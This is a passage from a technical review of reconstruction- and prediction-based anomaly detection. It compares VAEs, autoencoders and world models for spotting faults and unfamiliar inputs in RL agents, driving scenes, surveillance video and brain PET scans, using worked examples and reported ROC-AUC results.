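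The error in the car's turning speed did peak, and averaging over all the variables probably hid it. If 20 variables have errors of 0.1 each, a fivefold increase in one of them raises the average only from 0.1 to 0.12. Domberg and Schildbach had already suggested in 2025 that monitoring single variables or small groups may work better for local faults.

### An autoencoder that also receives the previous state

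*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction error itself, but gives both the encoder and decoder of the VAE the agent's previous state as context for reconstructing the next one. A next state that looks normal on its own can therefore have a high error if it rarely follows the previous state.

The linear VAE shows how much this context can matter. Without context, this VAE leaves a fraction $s^2/\lambda$ (the noise variance over the total variance) of an input's deviation from the mean unreconstructed. If the VAE also knows the previous state, its decoder can start from the best prediction instead of the mean, and $\lambda$ becomes the variance around that prediction. Suppose $s^2=1$, the states have a variance of 100, and their variance around the prediction is only 1.25. For a state that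 is 10 away from both the mean and the prediction, the errors are

$$10\times\frac{1}{100}=0.1 \quad\text{(without context)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times\frac{1}{1.25}=8 \quad\text{(with context)}$$

When the previous state almost determines the next one, reconstruction error is close to prediction error, even though the encoder receives the next state.

Prashant and colleagues trained five such VAEs for each of four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They tested the VAEs on 2,000 episodes per task, half of them unchanged and half with random changes to the agent's actions or to physical settings such as gravity. The VAEs' overall ROC-AUC was between 0.759 and 0.875, the highest of the five methods compared on every task. For changes to physical settings alone, another method did slightly better on two tasks.

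### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration normally places the threshold near the top of the normal errors, which limits false alarms. Prashant and colleagues instead place it near the bottom. They choose a fraction δ, sort the errors on normal transitions from smallest to largest, and use the error that far up the list. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration errors, the threshold is the 50th smallest error. The detector raises an alarm when none of the five VAEs has an error below this threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$, or 95% in this example.

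That guarantee holds only if anomalies have errors at least as large as those of normal transitions, because the calibration uses only normal data. The blurred photographs did not meet this condition. A single VAE would also raise false alarms on about 95% of normal transitions, because their errors exceed the threshold too. If the five VAEs made independent errors, requiring all of them to agree would reduce this to $0.95^5$, or 77%, but the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77%. Raising δ to 0.99 would cut a single VAE's false alarms to 1%, but would guarantee the detection of only 1% of anomalies, as would an alarm that went off at random equally often. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. Their ROC-AUC results are better evidence that the detector works.

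Another problem is that consecutive time steps resemble one another and so are not exchangeable. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, avoid this by giving each complete robot run a single score, the run's highest smoothed error, so that only the runs have to be exchangeable. They use the usual threshold near the top of the normal scores, but warn that false alarms may exceed the intended limit once hardware wears out, sensors drift or operators change their behaviour. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) also applies conformal thresholds to prediction errors, in a robot that reads gauges.

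### Comparing eight detectors on a Moon lander

An ordinary autoencoder did only moderately well in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of eight detectors by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026). They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs of a simulated Moon lander, whose state is eight numbers. They then tested nine kinds of disturbance, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and exaggerated movements, with 20 runs each. The table shows the five detectors with the highest average ROC-AUC. The false-alarm column uses thresholds that catch 95% of the abnormal time steps, and the delay column uses each detector's own alarm threshold.

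| Detector | ROC-AUC | False alarms | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of the normal data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between predictors | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |

PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action. It had the highest ROC-AUC for four of the nine disturbances, while the autoencoder led on none. But PEDM was very slow to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error on any held-out normal transition. Each run had only 334 steps left after the disturbance began, and a run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps.

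One of the hardest disturbances replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed state is itself normal, so a detector has to detect that it comes at the wrong time. PEDM did best, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.697. PEDM also did better when a disturbance was more severe. When the lander's movements were exaggerated, its ROC-AUC rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest.

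Mittag and colleagues compared each abnormal score with a normal one from the same time step, because some scores rise towards the end of every run. This matching lowered the ROC-AUC of one of the weaker detectors from 0.901 to 0.539. Their results come from one task and one trained agent, so the detectors may rank differently for other tasks or agents.

### Measuring surprise in the latent space

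*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, ICML 2025) compares codes instead of observations. Its agent is DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The agent's world model computes one distribution over the current code $z_t$ from the memory $h_t$ alone, and another from both $h_t$ and the image $x_t$. The KL divergence between these distributions measures how surprising the image is.

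To avoid choosing a threshold by hand, they also calculate two distributions with an empty memory $h_0$, one with the image and one without it. They treat an image as normal when

$$D_{KL}\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big) \le D_{KL}\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big) - D_{KL}\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures how much the image alone improves on having no information. If its two terms are 20 and 4, the limit is 16, so a surprise of 3 is normal and a surprise of 18 raises an alarm. If an image is so unfamiliar that the model does worse with it than with no information, the limit is negative and the detector always raises an alarm, because a KL divergence can't be below zero.

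Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule on 41 lasting changes in video games, small grid worlds and simulated robots. It gave false alarms on at most 1% of normal steps. They also tested a simpler score, PP-Mare, which decodes the codes computed with and without the current image and measures the difference between the two pictures. The surprise score had a lower ROC-AUC than PP-Mare for only two of the 41 changes. Its ROC-AUC never fell below 0.5, while PP-Mare's did for eight changes, two of which added noise to a simulated humanoid. PP-Mare compares two decoded pictures, so anything the decoder never produces can't directly increase the difference between them.

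### Is a small code enough?

DreamerV3's code is much smaller than that of the street-scene codec, as the argument by Domberg and Schildbach would require. In its standard form, it consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each:

$$32 \times \log_2 32 = 160 \text{ bits}$$

The codec used about 19,700 bits for a small image. DreamerV3's decoder also receives the memory of earlier steps, so the 160-bit limit applies only to the information it gets from the newest observation. That limit is severe for a camera image and may explain why the lander vanished from the predictions.

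The quadcopter's error covered only 12 sensor readings, so a 160-bit code would allow about 13 bits, or 8,000 different values, for each reading, although the code also has to describe the last action and the next waypoints. The broomstick therefore probably caused a high error because the model could not predict the blow, not because the code was too small to describe the quadcopter's new motion.

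Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the PP-Mare comparison to a world model that generates the next image without turning it into a small code. In a game about crossing a busy road, they made the cars invisible, changed their colours or froze them in place. The ROC-AUC was between 0.977 and 0.988, so a small code is not necessary for detecting such changes. It is not sufficient either, since the VAE in McAllister's robot car had a code of only 32 numbers and was a poor detector. None of the studies of agents changes the size of the code while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of code size remains unclear.

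### Does it depend on narrow training data?

Most of these agents learn a single task, often in a single setting, while a codec for street scenes trains on thousands of different streets. The model car shows that training data matter. The agent's prediction error fell again after Domberg and Schildbach let it continue learning on the real track, though the network and code size stayed the same.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found that narrow training data can also cause false alarms in a grid world. Their agent always started on the left and walked through a door to a goal on the right, so it rarely saw the back of the door. When they disabled the goal, the detector flagged views of the door instead. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

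Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, show that a VAE trained on narrow data can improve a robot arm's planning by checking the predictions of a separate world model. The VAE reconstructs each state that the world model predicts, and the planner avoids movements that lead to high reconstruction errors. With this check, a simulated cloth ended at a distance of 5.4 from its target shape, compared with 9.2 without it. The gains were smaller for a rope and a pile of grains. The tests covered only five scenes per material and measured planning, not detection. The figures also use the best weight for the reconstruction error in each case. For the grains, a poorly chosen weight made planning worse than using no VAE.

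But a detector trained on deliberately varied data can also work if it has a separate reference for what is normal. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitor a crane with a world model trained on simulated cranes whose motors had between 50% and 150% of their normal strength. The model can accurately predict the movements of a weakened crane if it is given the motor's strength. Beddow and colleagues therefore give it the condition of the healthy crane instead, estimated from a few normal runs, and measure its prediction error. They also flag changes in the estimated condition. In 240 runs of a real crane observed only by cameras, their method improved detection by 26% over the best rival method.

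### Does prediction make the difference?

The lander benchmark and the study by Ward and colleagues both compare prediction with reconstruction on the same normal data, so differences in training data can't explain why prediction did better in both. Ward and colleagues studied a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre, and their world model's prediction error outperformed an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A pretrained autoencoder supplied the image codes, and only the part that predicts the next code had to learn what was normal. However, both studies compare different networks, so network design may account for some of the difference.

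Zollicoffer and colleagues come closer to a test within one model. They plotted a trained agent's reconstruction errors in a normal grid world and in one with added lava, and the errors overlapped so much that no threshold would separate the two worlds. Detection from predictions was also imperfect, with a ROC-AUC of 0.765 for PP-Mare and 0.732 for the surprise score.

Prediction is the best-supported of the three explanations and clearly accounts for disturbances such as a push or a change in gravity. It accounts less well for unfamiliar objects that do not move. If a world model could encode any object, it would fail to predict a sofa on the road when it first came into view, but could then accurately predict that it would stay there. Ward and colleagues still found higher scores when they changed the colour of a block that a simulated robot had to push, although the new colour stayed the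 same throughout each run. Narrow training data probably explain this result, because the world model had learned only from blue blocks.

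## Errors across a whole frame and errors in one region

When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the wheels of their model car, the error in one variable peaked, but the average error over all variables barely changed. Averaging over the pixels of an image can likewise hide an anomaly that affects only a small part of it. Fog or darkness changes almost every pixel of a road scene and may cause a frame-wide failure, which is poor reconstruction across the whole image. Cargo that has fallen off a truck changes only a few pixels and may cause a regional failure, where only the part of the image containing something unfamiliar is reconstructed poorly.

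### How averaging hides a small object

Suppose a frame measures 256 by 256 pixels and an object in the road fills a square of 32 by 32. The object then covers 1/64 of the frame, or 1.6%. If the squared error is 1 unit per pixel in an ordinary frame and 10 units on the object, the frame's mean error is

$$\frac{63\times 1 + 1\times 10}{64} \approx 1.14$$

A tenfold error on the object raises the mean by only 14% and lowers the PSNR by less than 0.6 decibels. An object half as wide and half as high would raise the mean by 3.5%.

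Ordinary frames can easily vary by more than that, because a street lined with trees is harder to reconstruct than an empty road. If the mean errors of normal frames follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of about 1.47 gives 1% false alarms. The detector then catches only about 5% of the frames that contain the object, and its ROC-AUC is about 0.69. For a typical frame with the object to reach the threshold, the error on the object would have to be 31 times the ordinary error. If nightfall doubled the error everywhere, the mean would rise to 2, far above the threshold.

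### Four possible outcomes

The table divides the same frame into 64 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. It compares an ordinary frame with four others in which something is unfamiliar or goes wrong.

| Situation | Patch errors | Frame mean | Highest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street by day | all 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Night, and the whole frame fails | all 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost cargo, and only its region fails | one 10, the rest 1 | 1.14 | 10 |
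| Lost cargo that the VAE reconstructs well | all 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar cyclist missing from the reconstruction | one 10, the rest 1 | 1.14 | 10 |

The highest patch error can detect the badly reconstructed cargo, but it is just as high for the missing cyclist, so it would also cause a false alarm. No way of combining the errors can detect the cargo that the VAE reconstructs well. The codec trained on KITTI street scenes showed signs of both problems, since it reproduced a scene with an unfamiliar object but sometimes failed to reproduce familiar cars.

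*Anomaly Detection in Video Sequence with Appearance-Motion Correspondence* (Nguyen and Meunier, 2019) gives a clear example of an error in one region. Nguyen and Meunier trained an autoencoder on videos of a pedestrian walkway. When a truck drove onto the walkway, the autoencoder reconstructed the truck as a collection of pedestrian shapes.

In *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) show a similar failure in MILE, a world model for driving that compresses its camera view into a single list of numbers. Its reconstruction of one street scene leaves out a cyclist. They suggest using such failures to detect anomalies, provided engineers define normal data clearly and train the model accordingly. But one picture is weak evidence that the cyclist was missing because cyclists were unfamiliar, since a small code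 can also lose a familiar cyclist.

Normal but rare objects also cause false alarms in methods without an autoencoder. A method by Lis and colleagues assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, redraws the scene from these classes, and uses another network to find where the drawing differs from the photograph. To train that network, they gave some objects a random wrong class. Rare classes then appeared more often as errors than as real objects, so the network learned to treat buses as anomalies. In their work on latent clusters, Bogdoll and colleagues changed how often each class served as a replacement, which lowered the anomaly scores of normal scenes. Detection improved on one road-anomaly dataset but got worse on another.

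### Fog, darkness and city streets

A VAE can detect frame-wide changes perfectly in a favourable test. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, trained one on about 8,000 simulated images of a sunny highway. Their anomaly score was the negative of the VAE objective, so it included the KL term as well as the reconstruction error. They tested the VAE on new highway images, the same images with fog added, and 488 images of city streets.

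The ROC-AUC was 1 for both fog and city streets, but the city scores were closer to the normal ones, which makes city streets the harder case. The foggy images were copies of the normal test images with fog added, so only the fog can explain the difference in scores. However, the normal data were very uniform, and all the images came from one simulator.

Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, got much worse results on more varied scenes. They rebuilt an earlier VAE detector that uses only reconstruction error and trained it on 27,519 frames from 94 simulated drives. At a threshold that caught 95% of the abnormal images, the detector's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.540 for fog and 0.542 for darkness. The darkness test had equal numbers of normal and dark images,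 so a precision of 0.542 means the detector also flagged about 80% of the normal ones. For artificial rain, the ROC-AUC was below 0.5.

One likely reason is that fog and darkness lower the error by removing detail, as blur does. The KL term and the uniform highway scenes may have helped Henriksson and colleagues. The two studies also used different networks and different artificial fog, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

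Feng and colleagues tried to correct for the missing detail. They measured each image's entropy, which is high when the brightness values around each pixel are varied. If an image had less entropy than the average training image, they multiplied its reconstruction error by the ratio of the average entropy to the image's own, so an image with half the average entropy had its score doubled. This raised precision from 0.542 to 0.706 for darkness and from 0.634 to 0.788 for fog added to real street videos, but lowered it slightly, to 0.531, for fog in the simulator. The researchers suspect that average entropy works poorly on very bright images.

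A harmless change of setting can also make a detector less accurate. Feng and colleagues trained two earlier VAE methods on the simulated drives and tested them on the real ones, and vice versa. In six of the eight tests, the ROC-AUC was around or below 0.5.

Feng and colleagues' own detector was much more stable because its VAE receives optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Scenery affects such a detector less, and in two examples fog hardly changed the flow. With simulated data for both training and testing, the ROC-AUC was between 0.980 and 0.992 for rain and dangerous movements such as a car cutting in. Optical flow becomes unreliable when visibility is close to zero, so Feng and colleagues still use the corrected reconstruction error then.

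### Telling the two kinds apart

A self-driving car should react differently to fog and to an object in the road. In their paper on world models, Bogdoll and colleagues propose telling them apart by where the reconstruction error occurs. If the reconstruction is poor across the whole frame, the cause is probably a new geographic region, a change of weather or a different time of day. If it is poor only in certain places, the cause is more likely an unknown object or a known object in an unusual place, though these two are hard to distinguish. Detecting unusual behaviour requires prediction, because each frame may look normal on its own.

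The latent code is less helpful for this purpose, because an unusual code may result from a change in the whole scene or from one large enough object, and the code alone does not give a location. Bogdoll and colleagues did not test their proposal experimentally. They recommend testing it on simulated data, because large collections of real drives contain unlabelled anomalies that a model would learn as normal.

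Vojir and colleagues trained a detector to keep reconstruction error low on the road surface and high everywhere else. A second network combines the error map with a prediction of each pixel's class and outputs one map for the road and one for anomalies. This suits driving, where the main concern is whether the road ahead is clear.

In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) tested whether the spread of the error can separate the two kinds of failure in brain scans. They trained a VAE on magnetic resonance images of 653 healthy people from the CamCAN collection. They tested it on BraTS, a collection of scans of people with brain tumours, made with different scanners and settings. Many slices of those scans contain no tumour. The table shows how well the average error separated several groups of slices from healthy CamCAN slices.

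| Slices | What differs | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS without a tumour | source | 0.84 |
| BraTS with a tumour | source and tumour | 0.92 |
| CamCAN with an artificial bright spot | lesion only | 0.87 |

A change of source alone was almost as easy to detect as a lesion. A hospital that installed a new scanner could therefore get many false alarms on healthy patients. Matching the brightness values of all scans to a reference scan did not help, and the ROC-AUC for tumour-free BraTS slices was then 0.85.

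Heer and colleagues expected lesions to cause large errors in a small area and a new scanner to cause smaller errors everywhere. To measure this, they calculated the entropy of the error itself. Let $r_j$ be the share of the total error that falls on pixel $j$, and $n$ the number of pixels in the brain. The score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j \log r_j$$

$H$ is 1 when the error is the same at every pixel and 0 when it all falls on one pixel. If the error is spread evenly over 100 of 10,000 pixels, $H$ is 0.5. A lesion should therefore give a lower $H$ than a change of scanner, which affects the whole image.

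$H$ worked less well than the average error. For finding tumour slices among healthy slices from both collections, the ROC-AUC was 0.65 for $H$ and 0.72 for the average error. For artificial lesions, it was 0.71 for $H$ and 0.83 for the average error. One possible reason is that $H$ ignores the size of the error, so a tiny error and a huge one with the same pattern give the same value. The errors on healthy scans may also be uneven, for example, larger along the brain's folds.

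Heer and colleagues also suggest first removing scans from unfamiliar sources, using a score based on several separately trained models. This score was the best at detecting BraTS slices overall, but its ROC-AUC was 0.98 for slices with tumours and only 0.84 for those without. The filter would therefore tend to remove the slices that a doctor needs to see.

### Using the worst patch

If averaging hides small anomalies, one remedy is to average over a smaller area. Nguyen and Meunier do this for surveillance videos. Their network has one encoder and two decoders, one to reconstruct the frame and one to predict its optical flow from the frame alone. It thereby learns which movements normally go with which objects. They slide a window of 16 by 16 pixels over each frame of 128 by 192 pixels and keep only the patch with the highest motion error. The anomaly score combines the two errors in that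 patch:

$$S = \log(w_F S_F) + 0.2\,\log(w_I S_I)$$

Here $S_F$ is the motion error, $S_I$ is the reconstruction error, and the weights $w_F$ and $w_I$ bring both to the same scale. The ROC-AUC was 0.869 on videos of a campus avenue and 0.962 on videos of the walkway, while the best earlier method reached 0.851 and 0.954. These small gains may come from the network as well as from the patch scoring.

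The disadvantage is that every patch is another chance of a false alarm. A frame of this size holds 96 patches without overlap. If each has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold in a normal frame, and the patches are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is

$$1-0.999^{96} \approx 9\%$$

To limit false alarms to 1% of frames, the chance of a false alarm in each patch would have to be about one in 9,500. An engineer can achieve this by setting the threshold from the highest patch error in each held-out normal frame. This raises the threshold, so anomalies with moderate errors go undetected. The problem is somewhat smaller than the formula implies, because neighbouring patches usually have similar errors.

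In videos of a subway entrance, Nguyen and Meunier's detector found 61 of the 66 abnormal events but raised 18 false alarms. Three earlier methods also found 61, and two of them raised only four false alarms. Some of the detector's false alarms were for people loitering or stopping, which the labels did not treat consistently, and another was for a man who suddenly switched gates, so the use of patches does not explain all of them.

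Patches also did badly when the whole picture was unstable. In videos from inside a train, where the light kept changing and the camera shook, the patch score had an average precision of 0.490, while a similarity measure calculated over the whole reconstructed frame reached 0.798. For traffic at a road junction, the figures were 0.751 and 0.830. The whole-frame measure ignored motion and was less sensitive to small camera shifts, which may matter more than the size of the area it covered.

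### Dividing by each pixel's uncertainty

Some pixels are hard to reconstruct even in normal images, and their errors can hide a smaller but more unusual error elsewhere. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, therefore compare each pixel's error with the model's uncertainty about that pixel. They draw 20 codes from the encoder's distribution and decode each one into an image. For every pixel $p$, they calculate the mean $m_p$ and the standard deviation $s_p$ of the 20 values. The anomaly score is the average over all $n$ pixels of the error divided by this standard deviation:

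$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{|x_p-m_p|}{s_p}$$

An and Cho's reconstruction probability makes a similar correction, but uses the decoder's variance instead of the spread of the decoded images. The 20 decoded images may be almost identical in some places, such as a clear sky, and even a tiny error there would count heavily.

The VAE of Amini and colleagues also steers, because one of its 25 latent variables learns to predict the curve of the car's path. On recordings from a real car, the method detected every camera malfunction and over 97% of frames from a time of day missing from the training data. A change in the time of day affects the whole frame, so this result is little evidence that the method detects small objects. Averaging over the frame also hides small objects. If the ratio is 1 on ordinary pixels and 10 on an object that fills 1/64 of the frame, the score is again 1.14.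 To find the object, an engineer would have to keep the ratios as a map or average them over patches.

### Scoring objects

A fixed grid of patches may cut an object in two or include a lot of road around it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Making Reconstruction-based Method Great Again for Video Anomaly Detection*, run a pretrained object detector on each frame. They cut out every object it finds, along with the same area in the three frames before and after, and scale each cut-out to 32 by 32 pixels. An autoencoder reconstructs the cut-outs and their optical flow, and the highest object score becomes the frame's score. A distant pedestrian then has as much influence on the score as a nearby one.

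Before scoring, Wang and colleagues also change every input slightly in the direction that lowers its reconstruction error. They found that this lowers the error more for normal frames than for abnormal ones, which widens the gap between them. Their method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.903 on the avenue videos and 0.778 on ShanghaiTech, a more varied collection of campus videos. The best earlier reconstruction methods in their comparison reached 0.869 and 0.733. Without the change to the inputs, their method reached only 0.737 on ShanghaiTech, so most of the gain there came from changing the inputs rather than from looking at objects.

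An object-based score depends on the object detector, which learns a fixed list of object classes. If the detector misses a strange piece of cargo, the autoencoder never receives it and can't flag it. The score also leaves out the background. In thick fog, the detector might find nothing, so an engineer would need a separate rule for frames without objects.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

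Small anomalies are hard to detect even for methods that predict or reconstruct frames well. *Multi-Scale Video Anomaly Detection by Multi-Grained Spatio-Temporal Representation Learning* shows examples in which such methods produce large errors in normal parts of the frame, especially when the anomaly is small. Choosing the patch with the highest error would then often select a normal region.

Their network learns from short video clips, some with a frame missing. It has to decide whether a frame is missing, find the gap, and estimate the missing frame's features rather than its pixels. Training brings the features of the incomplete clip closer to those of the missing frame than to those of other frames, so the network doesn't have to reproduce every leaf and shadow in the background.

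Zhang and colleagues compared these tasks with ordinary frame prediction using the same underlying network. The table shows the ROC-AUC over all frames on ShanghaiTech and on Campus, a dataset in which the same event can be normal in one place and abnormal in another.

| Training task | ShanghaiTech | Campus |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the pixels of the next frame | 0.702 | 0.581 |
| Estimate the features of a missing frame | 0.812 | 0.652 |
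| Find the gap | 0.834 | 0.626 |
| All three new tasks | 0.851 | 0.673 |

This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated detectors, because the underlying network stays the same. It supports comparing features to detect video anomalies in general, but the scores combine anomalies of all sizes, so the evidence for small ones comes mainly from examples. Even the best result on Campus leaves many errors.

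### Separating normal and abnormal codes

Bogdoll and colleagues' latent-cluster detector classifies each frame by its latent code and doesn't use error maps. Unlike most detectors in this field, it trains on some anomalies as well as on normal data. The VAE has one prior for normal images and another for abnormal ones, so training pulls their codes towards different parts of the latent space. A clustering algorithm then assigns each new image to one of the two groups.

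The normal training images came from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. The anomalies, such as lost cargo on the road, came from two other collections. Bogdoll and colleagues removed images with fewer than 3,000 abnormal pixels from one of these collections, so the test provides little evidence about very small objects. The table shows the results for different values of β.

| β | Anomalies caught | False positives |
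|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 32.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 40.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 94 anomalies, so the difference between 98.9% and 100% would be one image. False positives are the larger problem. If one frame in a thousand contained an anomaly, the detector with β = 0.01 would raise about 356 false alarms for each correct one.

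A larger latent space improved both the reconstructions and the separation of the clusters, so this detector works even when the VAE reconstructs anomalies accurately. However, the network may partly have learned to recognise the collections rather than the anomalies, since different cameras and places affect the whole frame. Bogdoll and colleagues report that the detector also found small anomalies in images that otherwise resembled the normal data, which suggests that it did not rely only on differences between the collections.

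Bogdoll and colleagues tried to make small objects more visible by giving the VAE an extra input, a map of the discrepancies found with the method by Lis and colleagues. The map's average value was much higher for images with anomalies, but adding the map had little effect on the latent space. Because of the many false positives, they do not consider the detector suitable for use in cars. They suggest using it to select frames from recorded drives, so that a person could choose useful training examples from those frames.

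## Brain scans: limiting the latent space and stopping training early

A larger latent space helped Bogdoll and colleagues separate normal and abnormal street scenes by their codes, but a detector that relies on reconstruction error may need a more constrained one. In *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on healthy brain scans and found that those that reconstructed healthy brains best were the worst at locating damage.

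### Pseudo-healthy reconstruction

The scans come from positron emission tomography (PET) with a sugar-like tracer, so they show how much sugar each part of the brain takes up. Alzheimer's disease lowers the uptake in certain regions. Senellart and colleagues trained each model on five different splits of 545 training scans from 302 healthy people, with about 450 scans each time.

The VAE should produce a pseudo-healthy reconstruction, which shows what a patient's brain would look like without the disease. If it replaces the damaged tissue with healthy-looking tissue and changes nothing else, subtracting the reconstruction from the scan leaves only the damage. For a real patient, there is no healthy version of the same scan to check this against, so Senellart and colleagues took healthy scans and simulated the reduced uptake seen in Alzheimer's disease, in milder and more severe forms. This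 gave them both the healthy original and the exact location of the simulated damage.

The differences $r = x-\hat{x}$ at all voxels form a residual map. Some voxels have large residuals even in healthy people, so Senellart and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of the residual at each voxel $v$ over held-out healthy scans, and normalise the map:

$$\tilde{r}_v = \frac{r_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

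Suppose the residual is −0.04 at two voxels. At one, healthy residuals have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the normalised value is −1.2, which is unremarkable. At the other, they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the value is −4. This normalisation requires each voxel to show the same part of the brain in everyone, so the researchers first aligned all scans to a standard brain, which can't be done with street scenes.

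They also measure how much the damage affects the reconstruction. If $x$ is a healthy scan, $x'$ its damaged version, and $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$ their reconstructions, the measure is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}',x)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x},x)}$$

Both errors measure the difference from the healthy original. A ratio of 1 means the VAE recovers the healthy brain equally well from either version.

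### Better reconstruction, worse detection

Senellart and colleagues compared twelve VAE configurations, combining β values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 with 20, 64 and 256 latent dimensions. VAEs with less constrained latent spaces had lower error on healthy scans but worse detection. They then chose 64 latent dimensions and tried more ways of constraining the codes. The table gives errors in thousandths. Average precision measures how well the normalised residuals rank damaged voxels above healthy ones.

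| Model | Error, healthy scan | Error, milder damage | Ratio, milder damage | Average precision, milder | Average precision, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| β = 30 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| β cycling up to 30 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
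| β cycling up to 50 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Raising β from 1 to 50 increased the reconstruction error on healthy scans by about 11% and improved the average precision for milder damage from 0.48 to 0.56. For severe damage, average precision rose by only 0.03, about the same as the variation between runs.

The ratio overstates the benefit of a high β. It fell from 1.48 to 1.37, but only because reconstructions of healthy scans got worse. The error on damaged scans rose from 1.66 to 1.72, so the pseudo-healthy reconstructions were no closer to the true healthy brain. A model that produced the same average brain for every scan would have a perfect ratio of 1.

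For PCA, one can derive the trade-off exactly. Let $P = VV^\top$ be the projection onto the latent directions, and let $\varepsilon = x'-x$ be the damage. Then $\hat{x}' = Px + P\varepsilon$, and the difference from the healthy original is

$$\hat{x}'-x = -(x-Px) + P\varepsilon$$

The two parts are perpendicular, because $P\varepsilon$ lies in the latent subspace and $x-Px$ is what remains outside it. Their squared lengths therefore add up, which for $n$ voxels gives

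$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}',x) = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x},x) + \frac{\|P\varepsilon\|^2}{n}$$

The last term is the part of the damage that the model reproduces. Adding a latent dimension can only lower the healthy error and increase the reproduced damage. But the latent space can also be too small, because the residual map contains both the damage the model fails to reproduce, $\varepsilon - P\varepsilon$, and the healthy detail it fails to reproduce, $x - Px$, and the missing healthy detail can hide the damage.

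A VAE's error does not split this neatly, but subtracting the error on healthy scans in the table from the error on damaged scans gives a similar measure. For milder damage, the difference is 0.52 with β = 1, 0.46 with β = 50 and 0.37 with the Sparse VAE.

### Cyclical schedules and the Sparse VAE

A high β makes the decoder smoother, so the reconstruction hardly changes if damage shifts the code slightly. But it also makes reconstructions less detailed, which Senellart and colleagues try to counter by dividing training into three cycles. Each cycle starts with β = 0, so that the network first learns accurate reconstructions, and β then rises to 30 or 50.

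When the schedule's maximum β was 30, the error on healthy scans was 1.20, between the errors for constant β values of 10 and 30. The average precision for milder damage was higher than with either constant value. This suggests that the schedule does more than lower the average β, although the gains were about as large as the variation between runs.

The Sparse VAE changes the noise instead. The code for latent dimension $j$ has the variance

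$$\sigma_j^2 = \alpha_j\,\mu_j^2$$

where training adjusts $\alpha_j$ separately for each dimension. It starts at $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so the noise has a standard deviation of 22% of the code's value. A code of 2 gets noise of about 0.45, and a code of 0.2 gets about 0.045. The KL term pushes every $\alpha_j$ upwards, and only dimensions that clearly improve the reconstruction keep a low value. The decoder learns to rely less on the others, so training partly determines how many dimensions the model uses.

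The noise is largest for codes far from the origin. Senellart and colleagues argue that this creates a margin around the healthy codes within which the decoder still produces images of healthy brains. The codes of damaged scans may fall in that margin. The Sparse VAE had the lowest errors on damaged scans and the best detection of severe damage. For milder damage, the Sparse VAE's average precision was no higher than the plain VAE's with β = 50, but it reconstructed healthy scans better.

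### Thirty runs of the same model

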